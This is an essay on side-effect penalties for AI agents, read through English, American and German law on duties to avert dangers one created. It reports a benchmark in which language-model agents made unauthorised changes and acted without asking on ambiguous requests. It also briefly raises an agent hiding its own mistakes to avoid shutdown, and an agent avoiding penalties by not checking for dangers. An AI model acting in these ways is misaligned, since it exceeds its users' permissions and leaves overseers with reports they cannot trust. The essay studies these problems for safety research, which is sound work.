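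The test can also discourage the agent from preventing damage. In the earlier example of airing the house, the open door is the goal, so the vase's fall in the draught is a consequence of the goal. A baseline that kept the agent from interfering with such consequences would discourage it from catching the vase. The test gives the right answer for the belt and for the door on the way to the shop, but in those cases every means is unwanted afterwards and every consequence is welcome.

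### Asking which changes are allowed

An agent could instead ask the user which effects are allowed. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a method for this. It describes the world as a list of features, such as the position of each box and whether each carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features and may not change others, which are locked. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. Before asking, it works out which unknown features could matter to its plans, so it does not ask about a box it would never need to move.

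If the agent can ask the user only one question, about a few features, it chooses the question by minimax regret. For each possible question, it works out how much more useful a different question could be under the worst-case user preferences, and it picks the question with the smallest such shortfall. In 1,500 simulated trials on a grid with ten carpets, the method found better questions than a faster rule of thumb, especially when many features mattered and the agent could ask about only a few.

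Near the end of their paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the user could make a door revertible, so that the agent may open it freely but must return it to its original position before the episode ends. In the belt story, the user would mark the vase's position as free. The agent would then have no reason to put the vase back, because this design has no penalty for differing from a baseline. If the user marked the front door as revertible, the agent would also shut it, and if the vase in the hallway was locked, the agent would have to shut the door before the wind knocked the vase over.

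This handles both stories without the agent having to work out which effects are instrumental, because the user does that instead. But the user's answer can go out of date, as in the pond example. Locking features also brings back a fault of the starting-state baseline, because the planning equations rule out every state in which a locked feature differs from its starting value, whoever changed it. If a sandwich were locked, the agent would have to stop a person from eating it.

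The 2018 method assumes the agent has a safe way to do the task. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption. Its agent asks as few questions as it can, on average, to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user.

The order in which the agent asks its questions affects how many it needs. In one example, two routes both require changing feature 1, which the user allows with probability 0.5. One route also requires changing feature 2 and the other feature 3, each allowed with probability 0.6. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. Starting with the feature most likely to be allowed takes 2.24.

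Users do not always want the agent to stop. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) points out that these methods do not suit an agent that should do the job while keeping unavoidable side effects small. Its agent learns a penalty from feedback, such as a person's approval of its actions, then reduces side effects as far as it can while keeping its task performance within a set amount of its best. But the method is restricted to effects that appear immediately after an action. A person who watched the agent open the front door on a calm morning might well approve, even if the open door led to harm later.

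Lindner and colleagues suggest that when the penalty is high, the agent should ask the designer a question instead of losing reward. An agent that had just lifted the vase could ask whether the change should last. That one question would resolve the belt example, if the agent asked it.

Current agents built on language models often act without asking when a request is ambiguous. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies exactly which changes an agent may make to emails, calendars and support tickets in each of 201 office tasks. When a request is ambiguous, for instance because two emails match the user's description, no changes are allowed and the agent should ask before changing anything. All 11 models had system instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, with rates for individual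 models ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though the models tested are no longer the newest.

Training may help, but apparently not if agents are shown only their mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych trained several variants of an agent on negative examples, and none learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear. They conclude that agents have to learn to ask from examples of good questions.

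The benchmark also shows a problem with using permissions to govern repair. It counts every change outside the permitted set, except for a few bookkeeping operations, and it checks the full record of the agent's actions, not only the final state. If an agent wrongly cancels a meeting and then restores it, the restoration counts as a second unauthorised change unless the user permitted it in advance. This is defensible for a benchmark that measures compliance rather than harm, but training an agent on the same score would discourage it from correcting its mistakes.

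### Inferring permissions from the starting state

An agent can infer some of what a user wants left in place from the user's surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) reason in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that if people have been living in a room full of fragile vases and the vases are all intact, the people probably care about them. Their algorithm models a person, Alice, who acted in the room before the robot arrived. For each reward Alice might have been pursuing, it adds up the probability of every past course of action that could have led to the present state, then chooses the reward that makes this state most likely. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus a weighted task reward.

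The inferred reward lets the robot tell some welcome effects from unwelcome ones. In one simulation, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a fresh battery. The robot's task reward covered only reaching a door. Two agents with side-effect penalties, one of which used relative reachability, let the train stop because using up a battery counted as a side effect. The robot with the inferred reward saw that one battery had gone and the train was running, and it delivered the other battery.

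The method would probably also succeed at the front door. People go in and out of a house all day, so a shut door and an unbroken vase are good evidence that they close the door behind them. The belt is harder because the vase starts on it. If Alice had plenty of time to take the vase off and did not, she most likely did not mind, and the inferred reward would give the robot no reason to leave the vase somewhere safe. Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with apple trees. When the algorithm assumed that Alice had spent 100 steps there and picked only two apples, it inferred that she cared little about apples.

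"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" acknowledges a wider problem: the inferred reward usually favours keeping things as they were, while the task requires a change. It suggests separating what Alice was trying to do from the background conditions she maintained, or having the robot tell her about the conflict and ask. The method also misses preferences that nobody had occasion to show. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot broke it, although it avoided the vase when it was uncertain where she had started. The method would also miss people's preference for oxygen in the air, because the oxygen is not there as a result of anything they did.

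A user's later behaviour can provide information about their preferences that the starting state lacks. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let a person rearrange the objects in a scene while the robot's motion stays the same, so that only the moved object can explain the correction. Their robot learned preferences that it could not learn from corrections to its movements alone. A similar approach might keep an agent from removing the pond. If the user could easily have filled in the pond but put a bench beside it instead, an agent that repeated its inference after a year would have good reason to leave the pond in place.

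None of these methods takes account of who caused a danger. A robot that has inferred that Alice wants the front door shut will shut it whether the robot, a child or a burglar left it open, and the constraint on a locked vase likewise applies regardless of who endangered it. This may be welcome in a household robot, but it turns a limited duty to deal with one's own effects into a general duty to look after the house, and Shah and colleagues doubt whether a robot should take on tasks nobody gave it.

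## When does the law require people to avert dangers they created?

An agent that guards a house against every danger, whoever caused it, does more than English or American courts usually require of people. Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, illustrate the general rule with a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid a collision, but a bystander on the corner doesn't have to do anything. They also quote a treatise's example of an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope, who may legally sit smoking on the dock while someone drowns. *Liability for Nonfeasance*, a comparative study from Oxford, notes that the law is different in most of continental Europe.

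Courts recognise exceptions. Innkeepers have duties to their guests and schools to their pupils. Someone who starts a rescue must carry it out with care, and nobody may carelessly stop others from helping. A person whose conduct created a risk must also take reasonable care to prevent the harm. This exception, called creation of peril, is the closest to offsetting because it depends on what the person did earlier. In criminal law, it can make the person responsible for a result they failed to prevent, which is known as omission liability.

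### The burning mattress

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *R v Miller* (1983). Miller had been sleeping in an abandoned house for a couple of weeks. One night he came back from drinking, lay down on his mattress, lit a cigarette and fell asleep. He woke to find the mattress on fire, went into the next room and went back to sleep. Lord Diplock, who gave the court's only opinion, quoted Miller's statement to the police that he had nothing to put the fire out with, "so I just left it". The house caught fire and rescuers had to get him out. Prosecutors charged him with arson, which in England means damaging someone else's property by fire, intentionally or recklessly. A jury convicted him, and he received six months in prison.

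His appeals depended on timing. Ziff (1984) explains in *A Comment on R. v. Miller* that a crime of this kind requires guilty conduct and a guilty state of mind at the same moment. Otherwise, someone could become a criminal merely by approving of an accident after it happened. Miller started the fire in his sleep, when he had no relevant state of mind, and once he was awake and knew of the danger, he only walked away.

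The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction by treating everything from lying down with the cigarette to leaving the room as one act. The judges reasoned that Miller had adopted what he did in his sleep by knowingly leaving the mattress to burn. English judges had taken a similar approach in *Fagan*, where a driver accidentally stopped his car on a policeman's foot and did not move it straight away once he knew. The majority held that the assault was still going on when he formed the guilty intention.

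In *Regina v Miller* the House of Lords also upheld Miller's conviction, but Lord Diplock preferred to say that Miller became responsible for dealing with the fire when he discovered it. He could see "no rational ground" for exempting people who fail to counteract a danger they created, if they are able to do so and have the state of mind the offence requires. It did not matter that Miller learned of the danger only after causing it, as long as he could still do something to prevent or reduce the damage. Calling the fire brigade would count, so having nothing to put the fire out with was no excuse. Lord Diplock also blamed lawyers' habit of using the Latin term *actus reus*, which suggests action, for the mistaken idea that a failure to act can never be a crime in England.

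### One long act or a new duty

The academic Glanville Williams had favoured the continuing act as the explanation, and his fellow academic J. C. Smith the duty. Lord Diplock thought both led to the same result, and chose the duty because it was easier to explain to a jury.

The continuing-act theory and the duty theory sometimes lead to different results. *Cabining Criminal Omission Liability* (Babcock, 2025) gives the example of someone who accidentally knocks another person into a swimming pool, then stands and watches. The knock is over in a second and watching does not continue it, so under the continuing-act theory there would probably be no crime, though there could still be a civil claim. Under the duty theory, whoever knocked the other person in must help on realising what has happened. Ziff thinks the duty theory is the only rational explanation even for Miller's case, because Miller's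 own part was over and only the fire went on. Ziff also suspects that the Court of Appeal was relying on a duty without admitting it, since Miller could have avoided "adopting" the fire only by doing something about it.

The continuing-act theory covers everything Miller did from the time he lay down, much as the initial inaction baseline covers everything since the agent started. The duty theory begins when Miller wakes with the mattress already on fire, as the stepwise baseline would. But unlike that baseline, the duty theory gives him a reason to act now because of what he did before.

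American courts deciding on compensation often consider a person's whole course of conduct, not just the latest failure to act. They draw on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute. Abraham and Kendrick quote a comment in the third Restatement on a driver who fails to brake. Under that comment, the driver differs from a bystander who fails to help because "the entirety of the actor's conduct", meaning the driving as a whole, created the risk. The agent approaching the red light is in the same position as this driver. A court would count the earlier driving as part of its conduct, whereas a stepwise penalty treats the moving car as a given.

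However, lawyers sometimes treat consecutive acts separately. A treatise that Babcock quotes imagines a stranger who finds someone unconscious on a railway line with a train coming. The stranger may have no duty to move the person. But a stranger who has lifted the person clear must not then put them back, and would be criminally liable if the train killed them. This is the belt story with a person in place of the vase. If lifting the person off the line and putting them back counted as a single act, it would make no difference to the outcome, and Babcock accepts that it would not be a cause of the death in the ordinary sense. So putting the person back has to count as a separate act, compared with a situation in which they are already safe.

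Lawyers can reach the right answer in both stories because they judge a new harmful act against the situation just before it, but judge a failure to act in light of what the person did earlier. A side-effect penalty with a single baseline uses the same comparison for harmful acts and failures to act.

### Smith's general principle

Babcock quotes a general principle that Smith drew from *Miller* in 1984. Under this principle, if someone's act endangers another person's safety, liberty or property, or anything else the criminal law protects, and they become aware of the events creating the danger, they must do what is reasonable to prevent the harm. The duty applies even if they did not know of the danger when they acted.

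This duty is much narrower than a penalty on all impact. A driver doesn't have to do anything about a pigeon that flies up from the road as they pass, because nothing the law protects is at stake. The duty also doesn't require people to put things back as they were. An agent that opened a door to air the house could leave it open if it moved the vase out of the draught.

The duty therefore depends on whether the person's act caused the danger, whether they became aware of it, and whether they could take reasonable steps to avert it. Later cases have tested each of these conditions.

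### Causing the danger

In *R v Evans* (2009), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether supplying a drug was enough to create a duty to act. Gemma Evans bought heroin and gave some to her half-sister Carly, who was 16 and had recently come off the drug. Carly injected herself and showed signs of an overdose. Evans and their mother feared getting into trouble, so they put Carly to bed instead of calling for help, and by morning she was dead. A jury convicted both women of manslaughter by gross negligence.

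Carly's mother had a parent's duty to her. The trial judge told the jury that Evans could have a duty only if she had supplied the heroin, and that being Carly's half-sister or watching over her that evening was not enough. The Court of Appeal upheld Evans's conviction and held that a duty normally arises when someone has "created or contributed to the creation of" a situation that they know, or ought to know, has become life-threatening.

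Contributing to a danger is a low standard for imposing a duty to avert it. Under an earlier House of Lords decision, supplying the heroin could not itself have made Evans guilty of manslaughter by an unlawful act, yet it was enough to give her a duty to get help. Even in Miller's case, the causal link was less direct than it looks. Ziff points out that dropping a cigarette while asleep was not really Miller's act, so the duty must rest on his having lit it. Ziff also asks whether a trivial link would be enough when a danger has several causes.

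One way to limit the duty is to ask whether the act made the harm more likely. Babcock quotes an American court that used this test in a 1993 case about a woman who entered a nursing home after an assault. The court reasoned that if she had died in a fire there, the assault would not have been a cause of her death. She would probably not have been in the home without the assault, but she was in no greater danger of fire there than in her own house.

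The third Restatement sets a different limit: a person whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, but only if the risk is "characteristic" of that conduct. A driver whose car stalls in the road must take care to protect oncoming traffic, even if the breakdown was nobody's fault, though legal systems differ on whether the duty applies without fault. Abraham and Kendrick regard "characteristic" as an empty label. When conduct is negligent, courts can limit liability to the risks that made it negligent, but blameless conduct has no such risks. Some limit is still needed, because almost everything people do creates some risk to others.

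The probability test is more useful for an agent, since the agent can compare two forecasts. Opening the front door makes it more likely that wind will knock over the vase, but not that an earthquake will. The designer would still have to decide how large an increase in probability should count.

### Knowing about it

Miller knew his mattress was burning. Evans had once survived an overdose herself and recognised the symptoms. The Court of Appeal in *Evans* therefore went further than the facts required when it included people who "ought reasonably to know" of the danger. Smith's principle requires actual awareness. The second Restatement, like the court in *Evans*, covers a person who "realizes or should realize" that they have created an unreasonable risk. According to Abraham and Kendrick, the third Restatement does not require the person to realise it, although someone who could not have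 found out would presumably not have failed to take reasonable care.

Ziff worried that judging people by an objective standard could turn arson into a crime of mere carelessness. Ziff would therefore let defendants argue that they honestly did not foresee the harm, or honestly thought they had done enough. This problem did not arise in Evans because the offence was already one of gross negligence. What prosecutors must prove about a defendant's awareness therefore depends partly on the crime they charge.

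Side-effect researchers have a practical reason to prefer the objective standard. An agent penalised only for ignoring dangers it knows about can avoid the penalty by not looking for them. A robot that never checked whether the latch had caught would do better than one that checked and had to go back. But an agent that had to check for every possible consequence of its actions would never finish a task, so the designer would need to specify how much checking is reasonable.

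The cases also leave some doubt about what the person must know. Lord Diplock spoke of someone who becomes aware of having done an act that created a risk. Smith required awareness only of "the events creating the peril". Suppose a robot comes home, finds the front door open and cannot tell whether it or a child left it open. On Lord Diplock's wording, the robot might have no duty until it worked out that it was responsible. Ziff would accept as a defence an honest belief that one did not cause the harm. On Smith's wording, knowing about the open door and the wind might be enough if the robot had in fact left the door open.

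### Doing what is reasonable

The duty Lord Diplock described is to take reasonable steps, as Ziff explains, not to guarantee that no damage follows. Miller did not have to save the house. What counts as reasonable can be a question of degree, as *Green v Cross* (1910) shows. A farmer who had set traps for vermin found a dog caught in one. He went to see whether it belonged to a neighbour, returned to his chores and only then told the police, who released the dog two hours after he had found it. Two of the three judges held that magistrates could convict him of cruelty for failing to act. They did not say that he was guilty, and he did not necessarily have to risk being bitten.

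Sometimes the person who caused a danger cannot remove it. In December 1999, Thomas Levesque and Julie Barnes were living in a disused warehouse in Worcester, Massachusetts, when they knocked over a candle during a fight. They tried to put out the fire with their feet and a pillow, then left. They had a working mobile phone and passed several open shops, but they told nobody, and they looked around a music store and had dinner. Someone else reported the fire well over an hour after it started, and six firefighters died in the building.

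The trial judge dismissed the manslaughter charges, ruling that the pair had no legal duty to report a fire they had started by accident. In *Commonwealth v. Levesque*, Justice Cowin (2002), writing for the state's highest court, disagreed. The two could not have put the fire out, but "they could have given reasonable notice of the danger they created". A passer-by who saw the same fire would have had no such duty. The ruling let the prosecution proceed but did not decide guilt, because a jury would still have to consider whether their silence was reckless.

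Levesque and Barnes also argued that a duty to report would have forced them to incriminate themselves, because they were trespassing. Cowin answered that they could have reported the fire without explaining what they were doing there, and that the duty might exist even if they could not. The risk of getting into trouble therefore did not excuse their silence. An agent would have a similar motive for silence if it expected its operators to shut it down for reporting its own mistake.

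### The guarantor in German law

Under section 13 of the German *Criminal Code* (1998), a person can be convicted of an offence for failing to prevent its result only if they were legally responsible for ensuring that the result did not occur and the failure is equivalent to committing the offence by a positive act. German lawyers call someone with this responsibility a guarantor. According to the law firm MTR Legal's *Concept and Fundamentals of the Omission Offense*, omission offences often depend on this status.

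The section does not list what makes someone a guarantor, so courts and scholars have worked out the grounds. One is prior dangerous conduct, which they call *Ingerenz*. The *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* explicitly lists the equivalent ground, "the creation of a risk", alongside legislation, contracts and groups whose members have agreed to face a danger together.

*Ingerenz* has a different role from creation of peril in England, because German law also requires bystanders to help in an emergency when they can reasonably do so. Having created the danger makes a failure to help more serious. A bystander who fails to help commits a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. A guarantor who lets someone die can be guilty of homicide, although section 13 allows the court to reduce the sentence.

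A designer could copy this arrangement by giving the agent a small penalty for ignoring a danger it could easily avert, and a much larger one for ignoring a danger it had created. The agent would then catch a vase that a child had knocked off a shelf, but would not give up its task to patrol the house.

### Should a prior act always be necessary?

Babcock would make creation of peril the model for all criminal liability for omissions. People would be liable for failing to prevent a harm only if something they did earlier helped cause it. The reason is that anyone doing one thing is failing to do countless others. If a person had given to a soup kitchen or bought malaria nets, someone who died might have lived. If that were enough for liability, learning how cheaply malaria nets save lives could bring a person closer to a homicide charge.

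Babcock finds that most existing law fits the principle that people must avert dangers they created. For example, a landowner invites a visitor, a ship's captain makes a contract with the passengers, and parents make choices that affect everything in their child's life. Babcock accepts that Good Samaritan statutes, which require strangers to help or report a crime, often do not fit.

The example of parents suggests that the requirement is too loose to determine liability on its own. If bringing up a child is a cause of everything that later happens to it, then selling Miller his cigarettes was a cause of the fire. A prior act may be necessary for liability, but courts need something like the probability test to decide which prior acts matter.

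Babcock also tries to solve the timing problem in *Miller*. Babcock argues that someone who is creating a danger is also failing to stop it, and that this failure continues until they realise what they have done, which connects the act to the guilty state of mind. But Babcock says the law counts an omission only if the person was physically able to act. Miller was asleep when the mattress caught fire, so his failure to deal with the fire could hardly have begun before he woke. From then on, the duty theory explains the conviction without needing to connect it to the earlier moment.

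### Fair warning

In *Anglo-American Perspectives on Omissions Liability*, Reed and Sarahne (2021) object that people cannot tell in advance when a failure to act will be a crime. They want to keep requiring a legal duty, because this limits how far the state can interfere with people who are minding their own business. But they argue that American law gives no fair warning in any of the five categories they examine, including creation of peril, and that English judges have added duties case by case. They propose legislation for some situations, such as an accident followed by a failure to prevent the harm.

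*Levesque* illustrates the problem. In 2002 the court applied the second Restatement's rule to a 1999 fire, though it had not expressly adopted that rule before, even for civil claims. Ziff had raised the same difficulty about *Miller*, noting that when judges create a duty, somebody has to be the first person convicted of breaching it. The Court of Appeal in *Evans* dealt with part of the problem by holding that judges, not juries, decide whether a given set of facts creates a duty. Elliott (2010), in *Liability for Manslaughter by Omission*, would simplify the law further by removing from manslaughter the separate rules on the duty to act, because juries already have to consider whether there was a duty of care.

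The objection is weakest in cases like *Miller* and *Levesque*, since most people know without a statute that they should report a fire they started. It is stronger where the person's contribution was small or the danger was hard to see. A designer would also find it hardest to turn the duty into a penalty in these cases. A jury can decide what was reasonable after hearing the evidence, but an agent has to decide before it acts. An inaction rollout could supply some of the information in the table, such as what will happen if the agent does nothing, but it could not determine which harms matter or how much effort is reasonable.

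| Condition | What a court would ask | What an agent would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| The act caused the danger | Did the person create the danger or contribute to it? | What would have happened without its action, and whether the action made the harm more likely |
| The danger threatens something the law protects | Is someone's safety, liberty or property at risk? | Which changes count as harm, and to whom |
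| The person became aware of the danger | Did they know of it or, under the broader rule, should they have known? | That the danger exists, possibly that its own action caused it, and how much checking is reasonable |
| Reasonable steps were available | Could they still reduce the danger, or call someone who could? | How much time is left, what it can do, who could help, and what each option would cost or put at risk |

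## Does the duty arise when the dangerous act was permitted?

A German court would have to ask whether Miller did wrong by smoking in bed, which Lord Diplock did not ask. The same question decides the case of the agent that leaves the front door open. Opening a door to go to the shop is perfectly proper, so if people have to avert only the dangers they created by doing wrong, the agent may carry on to the shop even though the wind could break the vase.

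Heinrich (2024), a law professor, gives an example in a worksheet for students preparing for exams. On a winter evening in a wood, a passer-by steals a bottle of wine that its owner has left outside his car. The owner runs after the thief and trips him, which German law allows as self-defence, and the thief breaks a leg. The owner takes back the bottle, sees that the thief is helpless and leaves him there, and the thief freezes to death. The owner may be guilty of the minor offence of failing to help in an emergency. To convict him of homicide, a court would have to find that lawfully tripping the thief had made him a guarantor, someone German law holds responsible for a result they failed to prevent.

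Scholars have argued about such cases for more than a century. Mittelberg (2025) reports in *Die Ingerenz* that some still deny that earlier conduct can make anyone a guarantor, and that those who accept the idea disagree even more about what kind of conduct is needed.

### Breach of duty or mere risk

Under the prevailing view, the earlier conduct must have breached a duty. The argument is that a guarantor's much heavier sentence is justified only if something makes the danger this person's responsibility in particular. Causing the danger is not enough, because causation is neither right nor wrong in itself and extends to almost everyone. The law would also contradict itself if it permitted an act and then punished someone more heavily because of it.

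In the Freiburg lecture notes *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 2)*, Hefendehl adds that the broken rule must exist to protect whatever is now in danger. Suppose a householder falls downstairs while looking for a burglar, and the burglar runs away and leaves him to die. The rule against stealing does not exist to prevent falls, so the burglar is not a guarantor.

A minority holds that any conduct that raised the risk creates the duty, even if the conduct was lawful. Its supporters point out that people generally feel answerable for harm that results from what they did, whether or not they were at fault. It is also not clearly contradictory to permit an act and still impose a duty on the person who does it. A law that lets people drive at a certain speed does not let them leave someone they have hit lying in the road. The permission may depend on the driver dealing with whatever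 goes wrong, an idea Mittelberg discusses as conditional permission.

The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's federal court of justice, decided a case much like this in 1973 (BGHSt 25, 218). A driver within the speed limit hit and badly injured a very drunk man who was walking along the road. Nobody could prove that the driver was at fault. He stopped and ran back but saw no one, then drove on, although he thought he had probably hit and seriously hurt somebody. The man was lying unconscious on the road, where a lorry later ran over him and killed him. The BGH held that the driver was not a guarantor.

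In a later case, BGHSt 34, 82, the driver was doing about 120 km/h at night where the limit was 100 when he hit a rider who may have swerved into his path. He saw that the rider was bleeding heavily and went home, and the rider died about two and a half hours later. The driver could not have avoided the collision even at 100 km/h, so he was not guilty of negligent killing. But the BGH held that his speeding was directly connected with the accident and made him a guarantor, so leaving the rider there was attempted manslaughter.

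As far as anyone could prove, neither driver would have avoided the collision by driving properly. Both left behind a person they believed was badly hurt. Only the second was a guarantor, because of an extra 20 km/h that made no difference to the outcome. Hefendehl objects that this makes liability depend on chance. Most academic writers would make the driver a guarantor only if the breach had made a difference, so neither driver would qualify. That is more consistent, but surely both drivers should have stayed to help.

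German lawyers can accept that neither is a guarantor, because a driver who leaves an injured person may still be guilty of failing to help. They are arguing about how severe the punishment should be. If a designer copied the breach requirement but not the general duty to help, the agent would have no reason to go back.

### Lawful force against an attacker

The minority finds a contradiction in the prevailing view too. The law allows people who defend themselves to use only the force they need, yet under the prevailing view they are not guarantors if they then let the attacker die of the wound. Supporters of that view reply that attackers could otherwise impose a heavier responsibility on their victims than on passers-by who watched. The minority answers that attackers do not lose the law's protection once the attack is over.

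In BGHSt 23, 327 (1970), the BGH held that injuring an attacker in self-defence does not normally make someone a guarantor for the attacker's life. It allowed an exception for attackers who are not responsible for their actions, for instance because of insanity.

A later decision, BGH (2000), shows how much can depend on this rule. A man ambushed another with a bread knife after an argument in a bar. The victim's friend knocked the attacker down, took the knife and stabbed him three times in the thigh, which the trial court accepted as self-defence. After the attacker was defeated, the friend stabbed him in the legs at least four more times, then drove away knowing that the man would bleed to death without treatment.

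The trial court had contradicted itself about which wounds were fatal, so the BGH ordered a new trial. The friend was a guarantor if the later stabs contributed to the death, but not if the first three alone caused it, because those three were lawful and the later ones would then not have increased the danger to the man's life.

A middle view holds that any conduct that raised the risk creates the duty, unless it was self-defence. Its supporters make this exception because the attacker unlawfully brought the danger about. Heinrich also describes a version that requires either a breach or an act justified on some ground other than self-defence, such as damaging a stranger's property in an emergency. A careful driver, who raised a risk but needed no special justification for driving, appears to have the duty only under the first version.

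There is little reason to apply the self-defence exception to an AI agent. The exception keeps people who defended themselves from receiving a heavier sentence. If a household robot pushed an intruder away from a child and the intruder hit his head, the robot should call an ambulance, and nobody would think this unfair to the robot. Much of the case for requiring a breach also rests on the worry about heavier sentences, which does not apply to a term in a reward formula, but the worry that causation extends too far still applies.

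### What the leather-spray makers did wrong

From late 1980, a German manufacturer received reports that people had fallen ill after using its leather sprays. Many had fluid in their lungs, and some were in danger of dying. The company changed the recipe and went back to an earlier supplier, but the reports continued. On 12 May 1981 the managing directors held a special meeting, where the chief chemist told them that tests had found no sign that the sprays were toxic. They agreed to commission more tests and improve the warnings on the cans, and to consider a recall only if the tests revealed a genuine fault or a provable risk. The company began a recall in September 1983, after federal health authorities intervened.

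The BGH's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990, BGHSt 37, 106) upheld four directors' convictions for causing bodily harm, which covered 38 injuries that occurred after the meeting. In ten of these, the company had made or sold the spray after the meeting, so the directors had caused the harm by a positive act. In the other 28, the cans were already in the shops, and the directors were liable only if they had a duty to recall them.

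One director objected that selling the sprays could not have seemed careless until after the meeting. The BGH replied that it was enough that the law disapproved of the danger the directors had created, even if they had not been careless or otherwise to blame. The judges reasoned that the law generally forbids creating dangers that will injure people if nobody intervenes, and that a consumer-protection statute specifically banned products that could damage health in normal use. The directors could not call this a permitted risk either, because too many people had fallen ill for the cause to be the occasional faulty can that is unavoidable in mass production. The BGH did not think this made liability too wide, since directors who have such a duty commit a crime only if they are at fault for failing to carry it out.

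Hefendehl objects that a duty is supposed to guide behaviour, so selling the sprays could have breached one only if the danger was recognisable at the time. A court that can find a breach purely in hindsight has in effect given up the requirement of a breach. This seems right as a criticism of the word "breach". But the duty to recall only has to guide people once they learn of the danger, and by then it can. Fischer (2022), in *Die Garantenstellung aus Ingerenz*, similarly argues that the duty should not depend on how the act looked beforehand, under uncertainty, and proposes a compromise that judges the act as objectively as possible.

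The leather-spray judgment is hard to reconcile with the case of the careful driver. Driving into a pedestrian also creates a danger that will get worse if nobody intervenes, and if the duty can arise without carelessness, the driver's care should not have excused him. A court could reply that society accepts the ordinary risks of traffic but not the sale of poisonous sprays. The BGH (2023) still holds that socially accepted conduct does not normally make anyone a guarantor, and cites the driver's case as authority.

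### Lawful damage that leaves a debt

Under private law, a person can act rightly and still owe something as a result. On 27 November 1905 the steamship Reynolds finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a wind of fifty miles an hour that was still rising. *Necessity and Restitution* (2002), an article on the case, recounts that the captain signalled for a tug but none could come, and that the crew replaced the mooring lines as they frayed. The storm repeatedly threw the ship against the dock.

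In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a shipowner had to pay for damage to a dock, even though good seamanship required keeping the ship there during a storm. The court added that the dock's owners could have recovered nothing if the ship had become disabled in the harbour and the storm had then thrown it against the dock. The shipowner had to pay because the crew had deliberately kept the ship there and saved it at the dock owners' expense, not merely because the ship had caused the damage. Judge Lewis dissented, arguing that people who build a dock and let ships use it accept the risk of storms.

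In a 1978 example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought that the hiker was justified but still owed the owner compensation. Permission to use the cabin does not settle who should pay for the loss.

Both examples concern paying for damage afterwards, whereas the agent at the door has to prevent it. But the two are connected. Suppose the storm ends and the hiker is about to leave, with snow blowing in through the broken window. Someone who must pay for the damage should presumably also stop it from getting worse, if that takes only a board and a few nails. Mittelberg makes a similar connection in criminal law. He generally holds that the duty arises only from unlawful conduct, but makes an exception for people who damage an uninvolved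 person's property in an emergency. He bases this exception on a rule in the German Civil Code that allows such damage but entitles the owner to compensation.

The door story involves no emergency, and the agent did not sacrifice the vase's safety for its own benefit when it opened the door. But if it notices the wind and walks on, it saves itself a few steps by leaving the vase at risk. It is then more like the crew replacing the lines than like a disabled ship.

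### The door, the accident and the order

The views differ on the open door, an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and a danger that the user ordered the agent to create.

| View | Opening the door | Unforeseeable accident | Danger created on the user's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, judged by what was knowable beforehand | No duty | No duty | Duty only if obeying was wrong |
| Breach, judged by the danger that resulted | Duty, if the rule protects property as well as people | Duty, on the same condition | Usually a duty if others are in danger |
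| Any conduct that raised the risk, with or without the self-defence exception | Duty | Duty, if hindsight counts | Duty |

Someone who thinks the duty requires a breach would be arguing in a circle if they said that the agent was allowed to open the door only if it shut it again. The breach would then be the failure to shut the door, which is a breach only if the agent already had a duty to shut it.

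Suppose the agent gently closes a cupboard and, because of a hidden fault in the wall, accidentally causes a shelf of glasses to start coming loose. The agent could not have known this would happen, which is a good reason not to blame it for closing the cupboard. But it can now see the shelf and could hold it up, so its earlier ignorance is not a good reason to let the glasses fall.

The BGH's 2023 decision concerned a man who knelt on an injured flatmate because another man threatened to beat him, and who later failed to get help when the flatmate was close to death. The BGH held that even if the threat had excused him, kneeling on the flatmate remained unlawful and could make him a guarantor. A user's order is a weaker excuse than a threat. So if a user tells the agent to cut a branch above a neighbour's greenhouse, and the branch is left hanging by a strip of bark, the order should not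 release the agent from a duty to protect the neighbour.

The view that creating any risk is enough to trigger the duty needs an exception for when a user knowingly accepts harm that affects only their own property. Otherwise, an agent asked to demolish a user's shed would have to protect the shed from the demolition.

Heinrich records the objection that this view extends responsibility almost without limit. The carpenter who hung the front door and the user who sent the agent shopping both helped create the danger to the vase. Lord Diplock's requirement that the person know of the danger would excuse the carpenter, but an agent that works all day will knowingly create many small risks.

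German law imposes another duty that could apply to the door. Hefendehl explains that people who control a source of danger must keep it from harming others, whether or not they did anything wrong beforehand. But that duty would come from controlling the house, so it would apply no matter who had left the door open.

### The view built into the penalty

The formula r − β·d(s; s′) has no term for whether an action was permitted. A designer who uses the initial inaction baseline in effect adopts the view that causation is enough to create the duty, without the usual limits on that view. The agent is answerable for any difference it has made that the measure counts, even if it was defending someone, could not have known or did no harm.

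The stepwise baseline is closer to the position of a few German scholars who deny that earlier conduct can make anyone a guarantor. Heinrich reports their argument that liability for the original act gives enough protection. Similarly, the stepwise agent incurs its penalty when it opens the door and has no further reason to shut it. Critics of those scholars reply that this leaves gaps, and the stepwise penalty has one too. If the agent did not predict the wind, it incurs no penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and gains nothing by protecting the vase when the wind gets up.

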